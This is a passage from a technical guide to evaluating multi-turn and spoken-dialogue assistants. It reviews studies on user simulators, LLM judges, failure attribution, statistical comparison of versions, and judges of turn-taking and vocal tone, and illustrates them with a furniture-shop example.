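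The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator in *Lost in Simulation*, the same assistant's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They also recruited people in four countries for 18 tasks, chosen so that simulated runs succeeded half the time on average. Participants in the United States came close to that average, at 45.2%, but their results differed much more from the simulated ones at particular levels of difficulty. They succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded. Chance explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks, since five runs of a task with a true success rate of 20% will all fail about a third of the time.

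An average can also hide a group of users whom the assistant serves badly. In the same study, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results also reflected the second group's experience less accurately.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) describes simulators more favorably, as an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluation when the simulators use varied user profiles. Zhou and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise in which developers compare assistants broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A developer diagnosing failures should also check whether the same failure categories rank highest with people, because Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated users expose different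 failures than real users do.

### Testing chosen situations turn by turn

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) combines a script with a simulator to test maths tutors. Its 12 rules all have the form "if the situation is P, the tutor must do Q". For example, if a student says only "I don't understand", the tutor must ask what she doesn't understand instead of guessing.

Before each turn, the software picks one of nine student actions at random, such as getting distracted, panicking or making a wrong attempt, and a language model acts it out. Every action is equally likely, so rare situations get as many tests as common ones. Every tutor faces the same planned sequence of actions on a given problem. The judge first checks whether the simulated student performed the chosen action. If so, it marks each rule that applies to the situation as followed or broken.

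The researchers tested the judge on 500 conversations with known outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the tutor and was told to follow a particular rule in half the replies and break it in the other half. Three experts checked 100 of the conversations and found fewer than 1% of the items faulty. The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 2,655 of 3,145 cases, or 84.4%. The paper gives 92.6% in one place, but the counts support the lower figure. Accuracy was 100% for the rule on responding to emotions and 72% for the rule on adapting explanations.

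The judge was too strict, wrongly failing replies 2.36 times as often as it wrongly passed them. If half the cases were good replies, it wrongly failed about 22% of those, and at that rate a perfect tutor would score only about 78%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% as a tutor, so the judge's error rates on the staged conversations can't apply unchanged to real tutors. Using them to correct the scores would give Claude a negative failure rate.

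The table compares two set-ups with the same overall score. The short prompt asks for good teaching in general, and the full prompt lists all 12 rules.

| Share of checks passed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, short prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding with questions | 68% | 83% |
| Clarifying ambiguous messages | 2% | 31% |
| Explaining and adapting | 92% | 82% |
| Checking the student's work | 88% | 90% |
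| Responding to emotions | 98% | 97% |
| Handling distraction | 76% | 82% |
| Concluding a solved problem | 63% | 31% |
| Overall | 73% | 73% |

Claude needs to ask what students mean, and Gemini needs to accept a correct answer and finish. With the full prompt, Claude's score for clarifying rose from 2% to 47%. However, a category score can be far less stable than the total. Over five repeat runs, Claude's clarifying score averaged 38% with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the overall score varied by only about one point.

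This coverage makes the conversations less realistic, since most real students don't jump from small talk to confusion to panic. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well the results carry over to natural conversations.

### Finding the first fault

One mistake often leads to several others. Suppose the shop's assistant misreads order 4471 as 4417, finds an order for a desk, tells the customer that she bought a desk, and offers to replace it. A judge that marks every bad turn would record three or four errors, but the developer only needs to fix the misreading.

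To find the first error, the judge can go through the assistant's turns in order and decide whether each was acceptable given what came before. Hiding the later turns keeps hindsight from affecting the verdict. For each later error, the judge then checks whether the turn would have been reasonable if the assistant's earlier mistake had been true. If the assistant misread the customer as having bought a desk, offering to replace the desk would pass this test, so that error follows from the misreading. If the customer objects that she never bought a desk and the assistant insists that she did, that is a new error, because her objection gave the assistant the information it needed to recover.

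*SIT-Eval* describes a conversation in which Claude, as tutor, failed four of 29 checks, two of them in the last turn. The student had given the right answer, but Claude rejected it and asked for the intermediate calculations. This broke the rule on accepting correct answers and the rule on closing with a summary, which Claude could hardly give after rejecting the answer.

A developer can test the judge's choice by correcting the suspected turn and continuing the conversation from there several times with a simulated user. If the later errors mostly disappear, that turn probably caused them.

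#### How well people and judges agree on the decisive turns

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how to predict that a conversation will fail before it ends. They first asked three LLM judges to read 100 complete failed conversations from each of five collections and rate how much each turn contributed to the failure, from 1 to 5. The table counts a turn as decisive if its average rating was at least 4. For comparison, one of the researchers rated ten failed conversations from each collection without seeing the judges' ratings.

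| Collection | Decisive turns | Position of the first | Correlation of human and LLM ratings | Judges' agreement on decisive turns (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chats | 4.7% | 73% of the way through | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Requests for donations | 9.0% | 59% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Tasks in simulated phone apps | 11.3% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 9.5% | 69% | 0.54 | 0.48 |

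The judges agreed moderately with the human rater. This is enough to show that few turns matter much, but not enough to trust a single judge's choice of turn. On the ten app failures, the human rated 20.0% of turns as decisive and the judges rated 12.2% as decisive. Because there was only one human rater, we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

The most decisive turn may also not be the first error. In one household task, the assistant had to put a soap bottle on a countertop. It tried to take the bottle from a cabinet that didn't contain one, and the game replied that nothing had happened. The assistant then claimed to have the bottle, tried to put it down, and declared the task complete. In their caption, the researchers attribute the failure to the attempts to put the bottle on an occupied countertop, but the assistant had no bottle to put there. Apparently people reviewing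 a failure can also focus on its last visible symptom. Baidya and colleagues treat the ratings as descriptive and don't claim that they identify causes.

Their alert system learns only from whether past conversations failed. For each turn k, it computes a risk score s_k and a weight π_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts failure from

r = Σ π_k s_k

To predict outcomes well, the model has to give weight to the turns that distinguish failures from successes. Calculating these weights requires the whole conversation, so another network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The system combines these estimates with an ordinary prediction based on the same turns, and a separate policy decides when to warn of a likely failure.

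On the customer-service chats, the system's best accuracy was 87.4%, about the same as the best LLM monitor's 87.2%. Each decision cost less than a thousandth of a cent, compared with about two cents for GPT-5.2. The shop could use such a system to transfer struggling customers to staff, but it would still need a judge to identify what had gone wrong.

### Counting by category and condition

After identifying the first fault in each failed conversation, the developer can count these faults by category and then by conditions such as language, product, conversation length or whether the customer sent a picture. A condition can have many faults just because it is common, so the developer needs to divide each condition's count by its total number of conversations.

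Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) did this on a large scale for open-ended chat in *MEDAL*, but they recorded every fault, not only the first. They combined 400 everyday scenes with two simulators, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B, and six languages, which gave 4,800 opening messages. They also gave the simulators a personality and a mood, because early trials had produced overwhelmingly cheerful conversations. The simulators wrote directly in each language to avoid the cultural bias of translated English.

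Eight open chatbots, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered every opening. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked each simulated user message and sent unnatural ones back for rewriting. The researchers then removed conversations in which the simulator used the wrong language or slipped into the chatbot's role, which left 35,927 of the 38,400 conversations.

GPT-4.1 then judged every conversation for eight faults, mostly taken from ABC-Eval, and gave each one an overall score. Chatbots generally did best in English. Qwen models did badly in German, where some replies contained Chinese or English words, and Phi-3.5 and the smaller Llama struggled with Chinese. Larger models usually had fewer faults, although Aya Expanse with 8 billion parameters did about as well as models with 32 and 70 billion. Size made less difference to unsafe replies, repetition and lack of empathy. Even the best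 chatbot made factual errors in 2.7% of its conversations.

#### What people found when they checked the judge

Mendonça and colleagues chose 100 conversations per language for human labelling. Two annotators labelled each English, Chinese, French and Portuguese conversation, and one labelled each German and Spanish conversation. In the four languages with two annotators, agreement was high on factual errors (Krippendorff's α between 0.74 and 0.84) but only 0.28–0.40 on repetition.

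Six LLM judges then assessed the same conversations. Their overall ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.27 to 0.45, and GPT-4.1 and o3 did best. The researchers measured how well the judges detected individual faults using F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Even the top judges scored below 0.4 on detecting lack of empathy, violations of common sense and irrelevance. All the judges were good at recognising conversations without a particular fault, but that is easy when most conversations don't have it.

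In one example, a simulated user asked whether the chatbot had recent data on religious trends, and the chatbot asked in return whether the user had seen any. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the conversation full marks, while a person gave it 3.5 because the chatbot hadn't answered the question. The simulated user never complained. Mendonça and colleagues note that simulated users seldom point out a chatbot's faults, which removes a clue that could help the judge.

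The labelled sample probably overstates GPT-4.1's recall, because the researchers used its own verdicts to find conversations with faults. The finding about mixed languages in German is convincing, since anyone can see a Chinese word in a German reply. The finding that size matters less for empathy is much weaker, because a judge that misses many empathy failures could easily miss the difference between models. Comparisons between languages also need a separate correction for the judge's errors in each language. Otherwise, a judge that catches more faults in German than in English could make chatbots that are equally good in both languages look worse in German.

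#### Why the conversation is the unit

Turns in one conversation share a user, a topic and any earlier mistake, so ten faulty turns from one conversation say less about a model than ten from separate conversations. If each conversation has m assistant turns and the correlation between faults in the same conversation is ρ, the standard error is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

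Suppose the shop judges 500 conversations with ten assistant turns each and finds faults in 5% of the 5,000 turns. Treating the turns as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. If ρ, the correlation between turns in the same conversation, is 0.3, the margin grows by a factor of √3.7, or 1.9, to about 1.2 points.

The easiest way to get this right is a bootstrap. A program draws 500 conversations at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keeps all the turns of each, and recalculates the fault rate. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Baidya and colleagues resampled whole conversations for their correlations with human ratings. They resampled single turns for the human share of decisive turns, so those intervals are probably too narrow. When several conversations come from one scene, as in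 *MEDAL*, the program should draw scenes and keep every conversation generated from each.

### Comparing two versions

Comparing two versions is fairest when both are tested on the same situations. Suppose the shop runs versions A and B on the same 1,000 situations and records the first fault in each failed conversation. All figures are invented.

| First fault | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
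| Asks for information the user already gave | 48 | 12 |
| Promises something the shop doesn't offer | 14 | 47 |
| Guesses what an ambiguous request means | 30 | 28 |
| Ends without arranging what the customer asked for | 28 | 33 |
| All failed conversations | 120 | 120 |

Both versions fail 12% of the time, but they need different fixes. For A, the developer should check whether the customer's earlier messages still reach the model and whether anything in the prompt makes it ask again. B needs the shop's policies in its prompt and an instruction not to promise anything outside them. A rule to ask before guessing is worth trying in both versions, since a prompt with explicit rules helped Claude in *SIT-Eval*. To prevent unfinished requests, software could keep a list of what the customer wants and stop either version from closing the conversation while something is outstanding. Retraining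 is an option for any failures these simpler changes don't fix.

Before acting on a difference, the developer should check that it isn't chance. If b situations produce the fault only in A and c only in B, out of n, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that, out of 1,000 situations, 40 make only A ask again, 4 make only B ask again, and 8 make both do so. The difference is 3.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.65, so it is almost certainly real. Suppose also that only A leaves the request unfinished in 20 situations, only B in 25, and both in 8. That difference is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.67, which could easily be chance. A developer who splits the table by language, product and length will make dozens of comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. Surprising differences need to be checked on a fresh set of conversations.

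Someone should then read perhaps 30 conversations from each large category, and some that the judge passed. Reading them shows whether the judge applied the category correctly and whether the faults share a feature that no category describes.

### From the category to the cause

A failure category describes an error but doesn't establish its cause. In *SIT-Eval*, when GPT-5 received the full prompt instead of the short one, its score for handling distraction fell from 77% to 47%, and its score for concluding problems fell from 74% to 28%. But 265 of its 650 replies under the full prompt were empty, compared with 17 under the short prompt, so the lower scores alone don't show that the detailed rules made GPT-5 a worse teacher. The researchers call the empty replies a technical problem and don't explain why the longer prompt triggered them.

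A pattern in the counts can also mislead. Suppose 41 of version A's 48 repeated questions came just after the customer had sent a photograph. The most obvious explanation is that the picture made the model lose track of earlier text. The repeats could also come from a new instruction in A's prompt to confirm the order number before arranging a replacement, because the assistant starts arranging one when it receives the photograph.

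An experiment can separate the two explanations. The developer restores each of the 41 conversations to the point just before the fault, changes one thing, and generates ten new replies. In this invented example, the results are:

| What the developer changes | Replies that ask for the order number again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| A written description replaces the photograph | 68% |
| The new line is missing from the prompt | 5% |

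The instruction causes the fault, and the photograph only marks when the instruction applies. The unchanged condition is essential because a model that varies its replies will sometimes avoid the fault even when nothing is changed. The margins of error should again be calculated with the 41 conversations as the units, not the 410 replies.

Burdisso and colleagues used the same technique in reverse. Because they had planted the failures themselves, they knew the cause.

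The shop could reword the line so the assistant asks for the order number only if the customer hasn't given it. The shop should then rerun all 1,000 situations, because the original wording may have been preventing another fault, such as sending a replacement for the wrong order.

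## Judging both content and timing in spoken dialogue

Suppose the furniture shop adds a telephone assistant, and the developer gives transcripts of the calls to an ordinary LLM judge. A plain transcript omits when each speaker talked and how they sounded, so the judge can miss a fault or mistake it for a different one.

### What a transcript leaves out

The terms below follow *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, in which Yifu Chen and colleagues present a judge for full-duplex dialogue. The terms apply to recordings with a separate track for each speaker.

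- A pause is a silence within one speaker's turn, after which the same person goes on.
- A gap is a silence between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the other's.
- An overlap is a stretch in which both people speak.
- A backchannel is a short "uh-huh" or "right" from a listener who is following and doesn't want to take over.
- A barge-in is an attempt to take over while the other person is still in the middle of a turn.

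An interruption succeeds if the first speaker falls silent and the interrupter carries on. It fails if the first speaker keeps talking.

These events are easy to define afterwards but hard to recognise as they happen. A pause and a gap both start as silence, and they differ only in who speaks next. If the customer says "my order number is" and stops to look for the receipt, the assistant should wait. A backchannel and an interruption can both overlap with the assistant's speech for half a second, but the assistant should carry on after "okay" and stop after "no, wait". A program that only measures silences and overlaps can't judge timing either, because the right timing depends on what the words mean.

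In one of Chen and colleagues' training examples, the assistant gives a suitable answer too late. A user planning a ten-mile hike says the forecast is clear for the morning, with a chance of showers later. The assistant suggests packing waterproofs and heading down by 1 PM. It answers normally in the original version. In the altered version, it stays silent for four seconds before giving the same answer, so the two transcripts are identical.

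A transcript can also make a timing fault look like a content fault. In another example, a user says "I need to book a flight to", hesitates, and adds "San Francisco". The assistant starts speaking during the hesitation and asks where she would like to go. A plain transcript puts her whole sentence before the assistant's question. A text judge would probably fault the assistant for asking for information the user had already given, and the developer would look for a memory problem even though the assistant's only mistake was speaking too early.

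Transcription errors can also bias the judge. *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang et al., 2026) compared spoken answers from two voice assistants, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The transcription software made many mistakes with Kimi-Audio's answers because of their speed and intonation. GPT-4o, which read the transcripts, tended to prefer Qwen2.5-Omni, although human listeners had no trouble understanding Kimi-Audio.

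A simple improvement is to add start and end times to the transcript. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could notice bad timing from such a transcript. They moved one side's speech a second earlier or later in 26 conversations, without changing a word. The judge preferred the original to the early version in 21 conversations and to the late version in 18. The result for late speech could be due to chance (p = 0.076), though a second's delay may also bother people less than being talked over.

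Times given as text can therefore reveal some large errors, but they don't capture tone of voice. Li and colleagues also warn that human timing isn't the only correct answer, because it varies with speaker, language and setting.

### Errors of content and errors of timing

Chen and colleagues based their failure categories on public conversation datasets and ten hours of their own recordings of people talking to three commercial assistants. They count six types of error, but the table combines the two content errors because "interruption amnesia" is a special case of incoherence. The examples come from the synthetic training data.

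| Error | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual incoherence, including interruption amnesia | Gives a reply that doesn't fit the conversation, or forgets what the user said when interrupting | The user corrects the order of a trip to Barcelona first, then Madrid. The assistant agrees and goes on planning the opening days in Madrid. |
| Inappropriate barge-in | Takes a pause for the end of the turn | The user is trying to remember the name of a planning tool, and the assistant suggests two others. |
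| Overly deferential ceding | Takes a backchannel for an interruption and stops | The user says "okay" during an explanation of refunds. The assistant apologises and tells the user to go ahead. |
| Delayed turn transition | Leaves too long a gap | The four-second silence before the advice about the hike. |
| Ignored interruption | Keeps talking when the user needs it to stop | The user says she is vegan, and the assistant continues to describe an Italian restaurant. |

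Barge-ins and deferential ceding mean that the assistant reacts too readily, while delays and ignored interruptions mean that it reacts too little. The direction matters because fixing one kind of error tends to worsen the other. If the shop makes its assistant wait longer before answering, the assistant will cut off fewer customers who are looking for a receipt but leave more awkward silences. From a single timing score, the developer couldn't tell whether to make the assistant react more or less readily.

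The boundary of a "delayed" reply is also unclear. The instructions for generating delays suggest silences of 2 to 5 seconds, but the judge's prompt gives pauses of more than 3 seconds as its example of a long one. A 2.5-second silence could therefore be labelled an error in the training data but be acceptable according to the prompt. In the one real conversation the paper prints in full, the assistant takes about two seconds to start each reply, and the person who labelled it complained only about something else. Developers building a similar judge should ask customers how long a delay is acceptable, and should probably set a different limit for each language.

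### Two analyses and one score

The Dual-Axis judge receives the two-track recording and writes one analysis of whether the assistant's replies were relevant and coherent, and another of whether its timing was acceptable. It then gives a score of 1 if both were acceptable and 0 otherwise. For the flight booking, the model answer in the training data describes the assistant's question as plausible given the half-finished sentence, but gives a score of 0 because the assistant began speaking at 6.1 seconds and the user went on until 8.5.

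Chen and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no score. They argue that annotators agree on it more easily than on graded marks, that real user feedback is often just good or bad, and that users think a conversation went badly whichever axis failed.

The score doesn't show whether a call failed on content or timing. A call with an irrelevant answer and a call with a four-second silence both receive 0, and the difference is recorded only in the written analyses. Chen and colleagues suggest separate scores for content and timing as future work. They also acknowledge that a yes-or-no reward may give a dialogue model too little to learn from, and that it misses finer differences in quality.

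### Synthetic and real conversations

The judge is trained mostly on 6,361 artificial conversations, which total about 146 hours. A language model first rewrites a written dialogue from a public collection as short spoken lines. A second prompt inserts an event, such as an interruption, and marks the exact word where it starts. Speech software then voices each speaker on a separate track, with precise control over the lengths of silences and overlaps. Because each inserted event and its timing are already known, nobody has to label the conversations. About 60% of them are good and 40% contain an error.

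The researchers added 389 real recordings. One hundred are two-person conversations from Seamless Interaction, a public dataset from Meta. Software found stretches where both people spoke at once, and human annotators checked and labelled them. The other 289 are conversations between people and the voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Doubao.

For the human-machine recordings, seven fluent English speakers deliberately provoked failures. To test interruptions, for example, they cut in with a clear new command. A recording was a good case if the assistant stopped and obeyed and a bad one if it kept talking, and they aimed for about equal numbers of each. In the conversation printed in the paper, a tester asks about frosting for a chocolate cake and says "ok" while the assistant is listing options. The assistant stops mid-sentence and offers to help with any other questions, which the tester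 recorded as an error.

This is an efficient way to collect rare failures, but it has two weaknesses. First, the testers labelled conversations in which they had been trying to produce a particular outcome, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between them and a second listener. We therefore don't know how often two people would agree on these recordings, which is the natural standard for the judge. Second, half the cases are failures by design. Failures are rarer in the shop's ordinary calls, so the judge's precision would be much lower there.

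### Three stages of training

The starting point is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio. Chen and colleagues trained it in three stages.

1. The model learns to recognise what happens in a recording. From 4,904 synthetic examples, it practises listing interruptions, backchannels and other events with their times, marking who speaks when, and writing a full transcript with times.
2. The model learns to reason about quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the two analyses and a score for synthetic conversations, and the model learns from 2,670 of these to write the same kind of assessment from the audio.
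3. The model practises giving correct scores. GRPO is the training method here, and the policy is the judge itself, not a dialogue model. This stage uses 3,513 synthetic conversations and the 389 real ones.

In the second stage, Gemini reads a transcript with exact times and a list of the events instead of receiving the audio. For a deliberately flawed conversation, the input can also name the error. This makes Gemini's analyses much more reliable than they would be if it worked from audio. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given audio, it scored only 74.7% of similar conversations correctly. But because the input may contain the answer, the teacher model is partly explaining a given verdict, so its analyses don't show how to reach one from uncertain evidence.

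In the third stage, the judge writes four assessments of each conversation. Each assessment receives the reward

r = 0.5 · F + 0.5 · C

where F is 1 if the assessment has the required format and C is 1 if its score matches the label. An assessment in the right format with the wrong score therefore still receives 0.5.

This reward ignores the content of the analyses. A judge that praised the assistant's timing for a bad reason, or contradicted its own score, would still receive the full reward if the score was right. Ge and colleagues found this problem when they trained a speech judge with GRPO. The explanation contradicted the score in 39 of the 100 cases they read. They got better results from training on explanations written by GPT-4, and used that method for their final model.

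The Dual-Axis judge learns from written explanations before GRPO, which should help. Experts compared its analyses with reference explanations for 40 short recordings. They rated the Dual-Axis judge 4.1 out of 5 for consistency with the references, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.0 and GPT-4o 2.5. They preferred the Dual-Axis analysis in 22 cases, Gemini's in 16 and GPT-4o's in 2. The lead over GPT-4o is clear, but the lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance.

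### How accurate the judge is

The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The first four rows cover the yes-or-no score. For the last row, the judge had to decide whether a synthetic conversation was correct, had a content error, or included a speaker who reacted too readily or too little.

| Test | Conversations | Dual-Axis | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Omni before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
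| Familiar synthetic data | 273 | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.0% | 7.3% |
| Synthetic data from a new source | 233 | 96.1% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 8.6% |
| Two people | 53 | 86.8% | 66.0% | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| A person and a machine | 44 | 77.3% | 61.4% | 68.2% | 52.3% |
| Type of error | 40 | 85.0% | 67.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |

The rise from 7.3% to 98.5% on familiar data can't be entirely due to better judgment, because random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. The untrained model probably failed in most cases to give a score that the software could read, so much of the improvement may come from learning the format.

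GPT-4o's 56.0% is also about what a judge would score by approving everything, if the test has the same mix of good and bad conversations as the training data. GPT-4o classified most errors as correct conversations in the test on error types, which supports this explanation. In one example, an assistant interrupts the user. GPT-4o described the exchange as smooth and Gemini 2.5 Pro described the timing as immediate and natural, while the Dual-Axis judge detected the interruption. These commercial models date from 2024 and 2025 and weren't trained specifically for the task, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would perform.

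The most useful figure for the shop is the specially trained judge's 77.3% accuracy on conversations between a person and a machine. This is well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, but it rests on 34 correct verdicts out of 44, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 87%. GPT-4o got 30 right, with an interval of 53% to 80%. A difference of four conversations is too small to show that the trained judge is better on real calls, although its large lead on synthetic ones is clear.

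#### Higher accuracy with a lower F1

On conversations between two people, GPT-4o was more accurate than the Dual-Axis judge (92.5% against 86.8%) but had a lower macro-F1 (0.65 against 0.69). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for flawed and good conversations, so both groups count equally even if one is tiny.

Chen and colleagues describe this set as highly imbalanced, because people rarely make serious errors of timing or content when talking to each other. They don't give the number of flawed conversations, but three, four or five would each fit the published scores exactly. The counts in the table assume four.

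| | Flawed conversations caught | Good conversations wrongly flagged | Accuracy | F1, flawed | F1, good | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 4 | 1 of 49 | 92.5% | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Dual-Axis | 3 of 4 | 6 of 49 | 86.8% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| A judge that approves everything | 0 of 4 | 0 of 49 | 92.5% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o has high accuracy because it approves nearly every conversation, and a judge that never flagged anything would be just as accurate. The Dual-Axis judge is better for finding faults, but it catches only two more flawed conversations than GPT-4o and raises more false alarms. Two thirds of its flags would be wrong, so someone would have to listen to each flagged recording.

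#### What each stage contributed

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the judge without some of the stages. For the real recordings, the table shows the number of correct verdicts because percentages make small differences look large.

| Training | Familiar synthetic data | Two people, of 53 | A person and a machine, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 98.5% | 46 | 34 |
| All three stages, without real recordings | 97.5% | 44 | 25 |
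| Stages 1 and 2 | 76.6% | 45 | 32 |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 96.0% | 41 | 17 |
| Stage 2 | 65.0% | 24 | 28 |

Without real recordings in its training data, the judge's accuracy on human-machine conversations falls from 77.3% (34 of 44) to 56.8% (25 of 44). Chen and colleagues conclude that authentic conversations are crucial, but the third row suggests a more specific explanation. After the first two training stages, which used only synthetic speech, the judge got 32 right. GRPO on synthetic conversations alone then lowered this to 25, while including the real recordings raised it to 34. The 389 recordings therefore seem mainly to keep reinforcement learning from lowering accuracy.

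The full third stage added two correct judgments on human-machine conversations and one on conversations between people, compared with stopping after the second stage. Both gains could be due to chance. On familiar synthetic data, the gain was 22 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the judge learned features of the synthetic data that don't carry over to real speech. The overfitting hardly showed on the synthetic test, so a developer who had tested only on synthetic conversations would have seen a score of 97.5% and assumed the judge was nearly perfect. The first thing to collect for a judge of this kind is therefore a modest set of real recordings, kept out of training. It should contain a few hundred conversations if the developer wants to compare versions.

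The first stage seems well worth including. A judge trained with only the other two stages got just 17 human-machine conversations right, fewer than guessing would. It had learned to score synthetic conversations well but not to recognise the events in real ones.

### Judges of how a reply sounds

A reply can be correct and well timed but still sound wrong, for example when a cheerful voice answers a customer who is close to tears. The Dual-Axis judge's instructions don't mention tone of voice. Two other speech judges assess tone but not timing.

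*WavReward* (Ji, Liang et al., 2025) describes an earlier judge from much of the same team. The judge receives the audio of one user message and the assistant's reply, reasons in writing, and gives a score from 1 to 5. The training data contain several replies to each message. A reply gets 1 if its content is wrong, 3 if its content is suitable but its voice is not, and 5 if both are right. A low score therefore indicates which problem the reply has, information that the Dual-Axis score loses.

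The 30,000 recordings cover emotion, accent, age, speed, volume and similar qualities. In a quarter of them, the user doesn't ask for a particular voice, and the assistant has to infer the right one, such as a gentle voice for a tired user. But the researchers put exactly one second of silence between each synthetic message and its reply, so WavReward can't learn anything from the length of the gap.

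WavReward gave the correct score for 91.5% of its own test recordings, but for only about 74% of those where the assistant had to infer the right tone. On 120 real dialogues it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for GPT-4o's audio version. The real dialogues came from two assistants, one mostly bad and the other mostly good, so a judge could score fairly well by recognising which assistant was speaking. A test with more assistants would be more convincing.

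Written reasoning seems to have mattered more for WavReward than for the text judges in *JudgeLM*. A version of WavReward trained without it judged only 59.1% of the real dialogues correctly. Perhaps a model that must describe the voice in words is less likely to judge by content alone.

SageLM compares two spoken replies to the same message on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness, following instructions and speaking in the right manner. For each criterion, it picks the better reply or rates them as tied, and explains why. Manner covers emotion, male or female voices, and cartoon voices such as Donald Duck's. Ge and colleagues give SageLM the user's message as text so that differences between recordings of the message don't affect the comparison. It can therefore judge whether a reply suits a user who says she has won the lottery, but not whether it suits one whose tone of voice is the only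 sign that she is upset.

Ge and colleagues report 82.8% agreement between SageLM and people. This figure is an average over the four aspects that concern content, and it includes half credit for partial matches, such as when the judge declares a tie and people prefer one reply. Counting only exact matches, SageLM agreed with people 71.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for GPT-4o reading transcripts. SageLM did much better on the sound of the voice, with 96% for emotion and 83% for combinations of emotion and gender. Recognising a clearly happy or sad synthetic voice is presumably easier than deciding which of two answers is more honest.

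| Judge | What it receives | What it returns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageLM | A written message and two spoken replies | The better reply on each of five aspects, with reasons | The user's voice, and all timing |
| WavReward | The audio of one message and its reply | Reasoning and a score from 1 to 5 | All timing, and anything that spans several exchanges |
| Dual-Axis | A two-track recording of a conversation | Two analyses and a yes-or-no score | Tone of voice |
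| Gemini 3.0 Pro with a timed transcript | Words with start and end times | The better-timed of two versions, with reasons | Everything in the sound |

None of these judges covers content, timing and tone together, but the shop can diagnose problems without one that does. Ordinary software can measure every gap and overlap in a two-track recording, and a text judge with a timed transcript can check the content and most of the timing. The shop could use an audio judge for whatever depends on the voice, such as whether a customer who said "fine" was satisfied or had given up. People should listen to a sample of those calls, because even the best of these judges makes mistakes on real speech quite often.

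### Whether the Dual-Axis judge works as a reward

Chen and colleagues designed their judge to supply the reward for online reinforcement learning, and their abstract describes its output as a dependable signal for that purpose. In their statement of limitations, however, they say they lacked the resources to connect the judge to a training run and leave this for future work. They also argue that a reward for online training must be fast, but their tables don't report the judge's speed, and the judge has to write two analyses before every score. Ji and colleagues did not train a dialogue model with WavReward either.

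Later work has not yet tested whether a judge of both content and timing can train a better spoken dialogue model. Li and colleagues cite the Dual-Axis judge, but they compute their timing reward from rules, as the earlier system ORISE did. *AdaptDuplex* and *CharDuplex*, both from September 2026, train full-duplex models with an LLM judge, but the judge assesses the text of the conversation. *AdaptDuplex* has a separate reward for conversational rhythm.

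A developer who wants to try it can at least check first that the score responds to both content and timing. The timing test that Li and colleagues used on transcripts also works for audio. Software can take calls that people consider good and delay the assistant's track by a few seconds, or move it forward so that the assistant talks over the customer. A second set of copies can keep the timing but replace one reply with an irrelevant one of the same length. If the judge's score falls for the irrelevant replies but not for the shifted tracks, training on it would teach the assistant what to say but not when to say it.

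## Improving the model from stored verdicts

After the judge has assessed a set of conversations, the furniture shop can use the verdicts to improve its assistant without running a judge during training. The options below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Revising the prompt

A developer can give a language model the failed turns, the judge's reasons and the assistant's current system prompt (its standing instructions), and ask it to write a better prompt. The developer then reruns a fixed set of test situations and keeps the new prompt only if failures drop and nothing else gets worse.

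*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) automates this loop for several multi-turn tasks, including task-oriented dialogue. Giving feedback on individual turns and reusing earlier experience when rewriting the prompt made the process more stable. But results with the improved prompts didn't match those for tasks with complete instructions at the start, and performance on unseen tasks was hard to improve by prompting alone.

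A new prompt is easy to undo, so it is worth trying first. But it can't supply a skill the model lacks, and a long list of rules can cause new problems, such as GPT-5's empty replies in *SIT-Eval*.

### Choosing the best of several replies

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n replies at each turn, the judge scores them, and the assistant sends the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested this on open-ended questions with two judges. Selection improved the average score by 7.8 points with four replies and 17.2 points with forty. A separate model graded the chosen replies, but it came from the same family as one of the judges, which may have inflated the result.

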